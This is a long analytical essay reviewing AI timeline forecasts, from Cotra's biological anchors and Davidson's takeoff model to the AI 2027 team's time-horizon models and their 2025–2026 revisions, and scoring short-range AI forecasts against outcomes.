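Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) models AI progress using this quantity. It adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. According to Alexander, this moved the median about ten years earlier, to 2043. In 2025 John Crox checked the model's growth rates against Epoch's later measurements. Most of his corrections also apply to Cotra's forecast.

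According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their estimates for spending and the price of computation were close. They did not account for companies training models for longer, which made a modest difference. Their biggest error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 1.3-fold a year and which turned out to be about 3-fold.

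By the threshold formula, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes

12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years, or 12 / log₁₀(10.7) = 11.7 years

With 2020 as the starting year, the first rate gives a date of 2042 and the second gives 2032. Correcting only algorithmic progress raises growth from 3.6-fold to 8.3-fold and gives 2033, so that correction accounts for nearly all of the ten-year difference.

Alexander's figure of 3.6 is probably higher than the growth Cotra expected. He gives the same number for the measured growth in physical computation alone, so he may have confused the two. Cotra's own rates after 2025 multiply to between 2.4 and 2.6, and Crox put Davidson's at about 2.5. At 2.5-fold a year, twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years, which gives 2050. This matches Cotra's date exactly partly by luck, since she expected faster growth before 2025 and slower growth once spending neared its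 limit. But the match suggests that the forecasts were even further from the measured rate than Alexander reports.

The next table applies both of Alexander's rates to each anchor, starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020.

| Anchor | Reached at 3.6-fold a year | Reached at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
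| Long horizon | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, even an AI that needed as much computation as all of animal evolution would be affordable well before Cotra's median. The later dates in that column are probably too early, though. If spending kept growing at its recent pace, each leading company would need hundreds of billions of dollars for its data centres soon after 2030, so growth would have to slow unless AI was already earning enormous sums.

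AI companies have probably passed the lifetime anchor without producing transformative AI. Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor has failed too, because AI can already do tasks that take people seconds. This seems to misread Cotra's horizon, which is about the feedback a model gets during training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. No model has yet reached the anchor's 10^32 FLOP, either. Language models that learned mainly by predicting the next word can now do work that takes people hours, which if anything makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible.

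### How Davidson's model came to give 2030

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch's numbers. This simplifies the correction, because Crox changed two things. He updated the growth rates, which moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He also lowered the compute required for full automation from Davidson's 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, a figure he calculated from his guess that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the work of AI research.

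The lower threshold alone moved the date to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth in spending and research, and settled on an average of about 2030.

The growth rates come from measurements, but the 2.5% is a guess. Crox said it was hard to ground in evidence and considered anything from 1 to 10% plausible. The corrected model's agreement with the dates many forecasters now favour is therefore weaker support for those dates than it appears. Alexander's view that the choice of threshold hardly matters also needs qualifying, because a lower threshold changed Davidson's date more than faster growth did.

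### Why the estimate of algorithmic progress was so low

Cotra had very little evidence about how fast algorithms improve. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of programs that identify objects in photographs. They measured how much computation later programs needed to match AlexNet, the best such program of 2012. By 2019, the best one needed 44 times less than AlexNet had. The requirement had halved every 16 months, which means efficiency rose about 1.7-fold a year.

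Cotra also had a colleague's summary of a 2013 study by Grace, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months in six other fields. She then lengthened the halving time for her own forecast. Many researchers can work directly on improving photograph recognition, because it is a narrow task with a simple score. But nobody could work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative AI, because nobody had trained one. She thought such an AI might also need separate advances in language, vision and movement.

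This was reasonable, but it pushed the estimate in the wrong direction. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains that later research found the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019 researchers had already found most of the ways to do an easy task like AlexNet's with less compute, but the hardest tasks still had a lot of room for improvement.

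The study's error delayed the forecast date more than Cotra's adjustment to its rate did. With Alexander's figures, using the study's 1.7-fold rate unchanged would have moved the date from 2042 to 2038. Using the true rate would have moved it another five years, to 2033.

Cotra also put a limit on algorithmic progress. For the medium-horizon anchor, she assumed that better algorithms could cut the requirement by a factor of about 1,000 at most by 2100. Progress of 3-fold a year would reach that limit in just over six years. Correcting the rate but keeping the limit would still have left nine orders of magnitude to come from physical computation, and would have shortened the wait only from 21.6 years to 20.3. Alexander's claim that fixing algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close is true only if the limit is removed too.

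Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. She also expected many readers to want to change her numbers.

### Single numbers in place of ranges

Cotra used a wide distribution for the computation required, but mostly single values for how fast the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms would change. Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to run the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out in 2022 that this made the model overconfident.

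Suppose a forecaster in 2020 knows that the computing requirement is twelve orders of magnitude away and that physical computation grows 2.8-fold a year. If algorithmic progress is fixed at 1.3-fold a year, the requirement is met in 2042 and there is no chance of meeting it by 2035. If the forecaster gives equal chances to 1.3-fold, 1.7-fold and 3-fold, the requirement is met in 2042, 2038 or 2033, and the chance of meeting it by 2035 is one in three.

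Cotra's full model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those forecasters now consider most likely. She let readers change the inputs and see the results, but this helps only if someone thinks to try a much higher value. Using a range for algorithmic progress would have put the early dates in the headline forecast. Hobbhahn's version of the model had a median of 2036, though he had two more years of data.

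### Yudkowsky's case against the method

Yudkowsky thought that better inputs would not have helped. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary conversation with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others, he argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters can chart the first, but they know very little about the second and almost nothing about the third, and ignorance of either is enough to make the predicted date unreliable.

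He also did not think biology could fill the gap, because brains and computers use computation so differently. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts.

Yudkowsky also expected estimates like Cotra's to be too late. He argued that knowledge accumulates and researchers are always looking for cheaper methods, so by 2040 they would have found some way to build AGI whose cost nobody could have estimated in 2020. His example was *mixture-of-experts*, a technique that trains a model in pieces and uses only some of them at a time. He doubted it would lead anywhere, but it is now common in the largest models.

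His best argument was to apply Cotra's assumption to the past. If better algorithms halve the computation required only every two to three years, then someone using the methods of 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. Few people who remember the AI of 2006 would believe that. This was a strong reason to think the rate was too low, and anyone could have seen it at the time.

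Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the report. Cotra estimated when one very expensive route to AGI would become affordable. She did not assume that AGI would come from the methods of 2020, and if researchers found a cheaper route first, it would come sooner. Karnofsky therefore saw the forecast as a rough upper limit on the date. That is a good defence of the calculation, but Cotra didn't present her median as an upper limit. She thought the reasons to expect an earlier or a later date roughly cancelled out, and called 2050 a central estimate.

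Alexander credits Yudkowsky with expecting AGI sooner than Cotra did, but notes that the big change of approach he predicted hasn't come. Most progress since 2020 has come from more computation and steadily better versions of the same kind of system. The nearest thing to an exception came around 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. This uses extra computation after training, which Cotra's model did not count. Alexander considers the change too small to explain the error in her date, and he is probably right, given that the scale spans twelve orders of magnitude.

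Someone who accepted Yudkowsky's whole argument in 2021 would have had good reason to move the 2050 forecast earlier, but no way to choose between 2027 and 2040. The closest he came to giving a date was a 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would have killed everyone by the start of 2030.

### A few inputs that decide the date

The blogger nostalgebraist argued instead that the report, for all its detail, mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, companies will eventually be able to afford any amount of computation required, even enough to rerun evolution. Alexander rightly objects that working out when this happens is still useful. Nostalgebraist also briefly mentioned that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a single paper about image recognition. That forecast was the input that mattered most, but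 he used the point only to support his argument about hardware.

Nostalgebraist's conclusion that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things" is a little harsh. Her anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude, or 23 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, so the requirement deserved a lot of work. But the growth rate made a difference of at least ten years, and its least certain part got the least attention.

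A more serious charge is that the answer came before the analysis. Yudkowsky cited Platt's law and observed that the 2020 report fit the law by putting powerful AI thirty years away, in 2050. He suspected that "tunable underdetermined parameters" had made this possible. Some readers of Alexander's post-mortem similarly argued that 2050 was a date a respectable institution could publish, and that if Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have found reasons to adjust something else. They noted that she moved her median to 2040 in 2022 through several changes other than to that figure, so the model could clearly have produced an earlier date.

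Alexander doubts this, because Cotra had only one suitable study of algorithmic progress and most of her other inputs were about right. Karnofsky added that not everyone who used the report put transformative AI thirty years away. His own median forecast was about 2060, and several people he knew had medians no more than fifteen years away.

Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, had one of the earlier forecasts. He recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing each input to the value he thought most accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. Critics say that if the same spreadsheet can give either 2030 or 2050, people must start with a date they find believable and look for inputs that produce it. Kokotajlo agrees that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and says that his own intuitions play a central part in his forecasts. But he remembers the spreadsheet changing his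 mind about the date more than his intuitions about the date affected his inputs.

Nobody can check which came first. Kokotajlo's 2030 looks much better today than Karnofsky's 2060, but many people adjusted the same model, and some of them were bound to get a date close to whichever one later seemed likely. At least they each had to enter a rate of algorithmic progress in the spreadsheet, so Crox could later find the number that was wrong.

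## AI 2027 and its revisions

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 along with a timelines model. The model relied on the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, a measure Cotra didn't have in 2020, rather than on comparisons with the brain. It extended the trend in task length to the point where AI could take over the programming at a leading AI company.

### Time horizons

The measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR gives the same software tasks to skilled people and to AI models, and measures each task's difficulty by how long people need to complete it. It then fits a logistic curve to each model's results, which shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50% or 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours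 and 17 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. An AI with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained, that a computer can check the answers, and that the people METR times know about as much of the background as a new employee would. Most real work is messier, and AI does worse on messy tasks.

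When METR first published these measurements in March 2025, the 50% horizon had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 and about every 3.5 months since the start of 2024, though the faster rate came from only a few models. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, calling METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

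### How the model reached 2027

The model's milestone was a *superhuman coder*, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, 30 times as fast and far more cheaply. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) started from the best 80% time horizon of March 2025, which was 15 minutes. It used a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one.

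Nikola Jurkovic, who later joined METR, and Lifland disagreed about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic estimated 1.5 months of human work. Lifland estimated ten years of human work, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, because he thought METR's tasks were much tidier than real programming.

They also gave a 40 to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. Their reasoning was that a person who can manage a one-month project needs few extra skills for a two-month project, while going from one day to two days is a bigger step. If n is the number of doublings needed, the wait in months is then

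4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

instead of 4.5 × n. The table applies both formulas to the two thresholds, counting a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Wait with constant doublings | Wait if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The disagreement about the threshold moves the forecast date by more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by about eight months if each doubling takes less time than the last. The assumption about shrinking doubling times therefore matters more to Lifland's date than the threshold does.

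The full model brought the date forward again by assuming that AI would speed up its own development. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic guessed 5.5 times, with smaller speedups before that point. The model also included minor adjustments for cost and for AI systems that companies had not yet released.

The first model gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027. Lifland's was August 2027, and his most likely year was 2026. He put more trust in a second model, which separately estimated each delay between AI doing well on a test and doing an engineer's real job. Its median was December 2028, and its most likely year was 2027. After allowing for everything outside the models, Lifland's median was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028, and the median of three professional forecasters was 2033. So 2027 was one of the most likely years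 in every model, but nobody's overall median. Alexander advised readers of Astral Codex Ten to think of the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one.

The calculation also didn't produce the scenario's date. The team had formed its views and mostly finished writing before METR published its graph, so the model is better seen as a check on a date they already believed. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, choosing what seemed most likely to happen next, which may have made the date a little early. Work can usually run late by more than it can finish early. If a project has two stages that will each most likely take a month but could take a year, the most likely total is more than two months, because a delay in either stage delays the whole project.

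### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long critique aimed mainly at the model's assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. In the formula above, 0.9ⁿ approaches zero as n grows, so the wait can never exceed 45 months. The time horizon therefore follows the same kind of curve as von Foerster's population and becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever it was at the start and whatever level a superhuman coder needs.

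A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date was still in 2026, and its median was 2035. If we use only the curve with shrinking doubling times, this 60-billion-fold cut delays Lifland's date by eight months. The forecast date depends little on METR's measurements, since even a huge change in AI's current ability barely moves it.

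titotal also objected that the team had entered the 10% as a single number with no range, although few inputs mattered more, and had little evidence for it. One of the arguments even pointed the wrong way. The team had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them than they used to. But if older models sat unreleased for longer, the true gaps between models are wider than the release dates suggest, and progress has been slower. Lifland agreed to remove that argument.

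Other evidence gives little support to the idea that each doubling takes less time than the last. METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear speed-up on several measures, but it seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and may not extend to work that is hard to check. With data from only a handful of models, a single shift to a faster exponential would look much like the start of endless acceleration.

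Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025. He gave a range to the rate at which the doublings shrink and made faster-than-exponential growth less likely at short horizons. The second change is also his answer to the nanosecond test, since someone who starts the model at a tiny horizon should lower the chance that growth is already accelerating there. That's a fair reply about nanoseconds, but it isn't evidence that the doublings shrink at longer horizons. The revisions moved the time-horizon model's median from August 2027 to February 2029. Most of the delay, about 13 months, came from another change, a better treatment of diminishing returns in research.

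titotal thought most of the objections survived the revision. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* grants that some of them were useful in building its replacement. Others were split. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* complains that titotal demanded too close a match with past data, while the author of *The practical value of flawed models* had found the curve suspicious enough to set its probability to about zero. titotal was right about the curve. This weakens the case for 2027 without showing that 2027 was a bad guess, because the date never rested on the curve alone.

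The team had also shared a graph whose curve mistakenly rose faster than the model's own path to a superhuman coder in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that METR's 80% horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken curve but 1.04 times the pace of the correct one. Anyone who had checked AI's progress against the published graph would have thought it was about a third slower than predicted, when it was almost on schedule.

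### The dates from 2025 to 2026

The team replaced the model in December 2025 and changed its milestone to the *Automated Coder*, which exists once an AI company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This is easier to reach than a superhuman coder, which also has to be 30 times as fast. A later milestone, the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

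| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland, time-horizon model | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| April 2025 | Lifland, overall | Superhuman coder | 2030 |
| May 2025 | Lifland, time-horizon model | Superhuman coder | February 2029 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | late 2029 |
| January 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | early 2032 |
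| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | mid-2028 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Brendan Halstead | Automated Coder | January 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | Automated Coder | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | about the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely during 2027 |

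The predicted dates for an Automated Coder have only moved earlier, but the milestone is too new for those predictions to cover the 2025 shift to later dates, when Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI from 2028 to the end of 2030.

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025 and put measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% instead. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best model got 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if computing power and staff also grew more slowly. With more data, the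 team raised the grade to about 75% in July and to between 70 and 90% in August.

Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes this mainly to METR's data. Newer models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

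A simple exponential shows roughly how much each change mattered. If the 80% horizon starts at one hour, the faster doubling brings a three-year horizon forward by about 19 months, and lowering the requirement to one year brings the date forward by another six. Kokotajlo deserves credit for basing the larger change on measurements, but the six-month change rested on an impression.

By August the team had become less happy with time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call it a huge weakness that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Two new methods use AI companies' revenue and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, then

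months to wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that uplift minus 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

Uplift has a clearer threshold than time horizons do, but its present level is very hard to measure. In a 2025 METR experiment, AI made experienced programmers 19% slower, although they believed it was speeding them up. Bowley (2026) explains in *METR's developer productivity research* that the follow-up ran into trouble because many programmers now refused to work without AI and so couldn't serve as a comparison group. The follow-up's unreliable figures suggested an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, while Anthropic's employees reported about 4 in an internal survey.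 With Kokotajlo's other numbers, an uplift of 1.04 puts the Automated Coder in spring 2030, and an uplift of 4 puts it in autumn 2027.

All three methods gave similar dates in August, which the team found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is only mild support for those dates, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three methods.

### AI speeding up AI research

The move in November was much bigger, mostly because of one report. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining internal data and interviewing researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. METR also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

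Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, turned this into an estimate that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive of the team's, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. It put reality five months *ahead* of the scenario on this measure. (The grades of 65% and 75% covered a wider set of predictions, including test scores and company valuations, so the two results can both be right.)

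A 1.7-fold speed-up sounds modest beside talk of an intelligence explosion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows why it isn't, using the doubled overall pace. If computation and algorithms each supply half of the growth in effective compute, and computation grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. But researchers also need computation for experiments. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally,

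research effort = √(labour × computation for experiments)

so tripling the effort with the same computation takes nine times the labour. Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in its report, uses a range of 2 to 3 for algorithms and gets 4 to 9 for labour. She raises this to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12. On this reckoning, each researcher gets about ten days of work done in a day.

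If better AI keeps adding research labour, progress could accelerate very quickly, and Cotra's simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks the METR report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, because improvements in AI have added much more research labour than he expected. He thinks it is only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computation for experiments had already made extra labour nearly useless, but the shortage could still limit progress later.

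The number behind all this is uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The main published figure comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models gives 1.4.

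If 1.4 is right and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI's contribution is only about 1.3-fold. That would have been little surprise to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's staff still settled on about 2 after seeing the redacted evidence, which is some reason to favor the higher figure, but outsiders can't check their reasons.

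Lifland and colleagues used the report to estimate, in several ways, when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI gave late 2027, and employees' estimates of their own uplift gave mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its main model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027, but it was later if those runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May. These results are close together, though most rely on the same METR estimate or on Anthropic's own data. The team published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

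### From 27 hours to a year

METR's newest measurements show how much a forecast date still depends on the growth rate and the threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that 50% time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software work, were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The following table is an illustration, not a forecast. It extends that trend at a constant 3.6-month doubling time, then at the 7-month doubling time of 2019 to 2025. Every figure is for 50% success.

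| 50% time horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

The one-year horizon arrives in autumn 2028 at the faster rate and in mid-2030 at the slower one. The starting point is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR, using its older tasks, estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, growing from the low end of that interval to the high end would take 13 months.

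A one-year horizon on METR's tasks also might not mean that AI could do a year of a researcher's work. METR's November tests included some that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the new tests useful.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar objection using data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the time horizons he infers from METR's trend are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's models achieved on real research work, and 41 times as long as those Google's models achieved. The *AI 2027* scenario was off by a factor of more than 100. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of 18 months if each doubling takes 3.6 months and nearly three years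 if each takes 7 months. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, in which case no fixed delay would correct for it.

Naam discusses some replies, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a lot at the 80% success threshold, because if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect AI would barely reach it. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to read METR's hours as hours of ordinary work.

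### Updating or guessing

Critics of these forecasts tend to be too harsh, treating each revision as an admission of failure. A forecaster who ignored a year of new measurements would do a worse job, and the *AI 2027* team explains its changes in enough detail for others to dispute them. Its dates have also moved both earlier and later, so the direction of Kokotajlo's next revision would have been hard to guess. It was easy to guess for the oil forecasters, who mostly postponed their peaks, and for Musk, who postponed his robotaxis every year.

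The wide ranges also make the revisions look less erratic. In August, Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070. A forecaster with a range that wide can move his median by two years without contradicting his earlier forecasts.

The size of the latest move is harder to excuse. In January Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was early 2032, and ten months later he thought a harder milestone would probably arrive in 2027. A reader who had planned around the first date would have lost more than four of their six years. The team had also given only a 4% probability to the speed-up that METR then reported. One such miss can be bad luck, but this one concerned the feedback from AI to AI research, on which much of the forecast depends. Lifland's estimate of that feedback had moved the date later in May 2025, when he took better account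 of diminishing returns. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had missed the speed-up but reached no firm conclusion.

The revisions are mostly good updating, but the team's method can't yet fix a date to within a few years. More measurements of the same kind may not help much, because the team's largest disagreements are about what the measurements mean: how long a horizon is long enough, how much faster AI makes a researcher, and whether the gains will keep producing further gains. Still, anyone will be able to score the November forecast at the start of 2028, unless there is a deliberate slowdown.

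## Short-range AI forecasts scored in 2025 and 2026

Many AI forecasts that looked one to three years ahead could be scored in 2025 and 2026. Most underestimated what AI would be able to do. Forecasts of its effect on the wider economy have been more accurate so far.

### Two early contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, offered prizes for predicting the best AI scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The forecasters expected the best score to rise from about 7% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by about ten percentage points. They overestimated progress on only one benchmark, which tested how well image classifiers resist tampering.

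In the much larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in relevant fields answered questions about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that came due first. The biggest surprise was the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Those forecasts have Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

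The same people also underestimated AI's scores on three other tests. Across all four questions, the superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts assigned them 24.6%.

The experts may have done better because they were more optimistic about technology, not because they understood AI better. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, where optimism was a mistake. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

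On average, neither group's members beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, not even the forecasters with excellent records. The rule had an advantage because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

### Todd's scores

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects new forecasts every month. Tetlock and Karger describe a panel of 339 experts, and superforecasters and members of the public answer many of the same questions. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, joined in August 2025, and in October 2026 he scored his own and other people's forecasts against what had happened.

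| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
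| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were more optimistic than most, but AI still passed both levels a year early. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030. His forecast of a six-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 looked about right in October.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Experts also underestimated AI less than superforecasters did in the 2022 tournament. But Todd's ranking is based on fewer independent forecasting errors than the table suggests, because the same improvement in the models raised mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue.

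### Why Todd's forecasts were too low

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. The first is that AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last. The second is that he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Suppose a quantity that had been doubling every 7 months has recently begun to double every 3.5 months, roughly as METR's time horizons had. Over the next 14 months, it will grow by a factor of 4 on the old trend or 16 on the new one. A forecast of 8, halfway between them in doublings, will be half the true figure if the new trend holds and twice the true figure if the old one returns. That is a sensible hedge for someone who has to give a single number. But a forecaster who thinks the two trends equally likely should put most of the probability near 4 and near 16, and Todd's forecasts often fell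 between the two.

His second mistake was to measure progress on benchmarks in percentage points. He would have treated a rise from 10% to 12% as the same amount of progress as a rise from 2% to 4%. If scores are doubling at a steady rate, the equivalent step is from 10% to 20%.

A score can't keep doubling, because it can't exceed 100%. The log-odds scale, ln(score / (1 − score)), which Marchetti used for energy shares, works over the whole range.

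The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Extrapolating that gain to September 2026 gives 70% if the trend is linear in percentage points and 91% if it is linear in log-odds. The actual score was 94%.

But the 2% was already out of date when 2025 began, because OpenAI had just announced o3, a model that scored 24%. A forecaster who started from 24% would have predicted 53% on the first scale and 55% on the second. Changing the starting score makes a bigger difference than changing the scale, and the more up-to-date score gives the worse forecast. Todd's diagnosis is right about low scores, but applying it here wouldn't have reliably produced the right number.

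### Forecasters who got 2025 about right

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. They mostly didn't underestimate AI, though according to Todd's title "almost everyone" did. Most had worked or studied in the field, usually for five years or less. They were hardly typical, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

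| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
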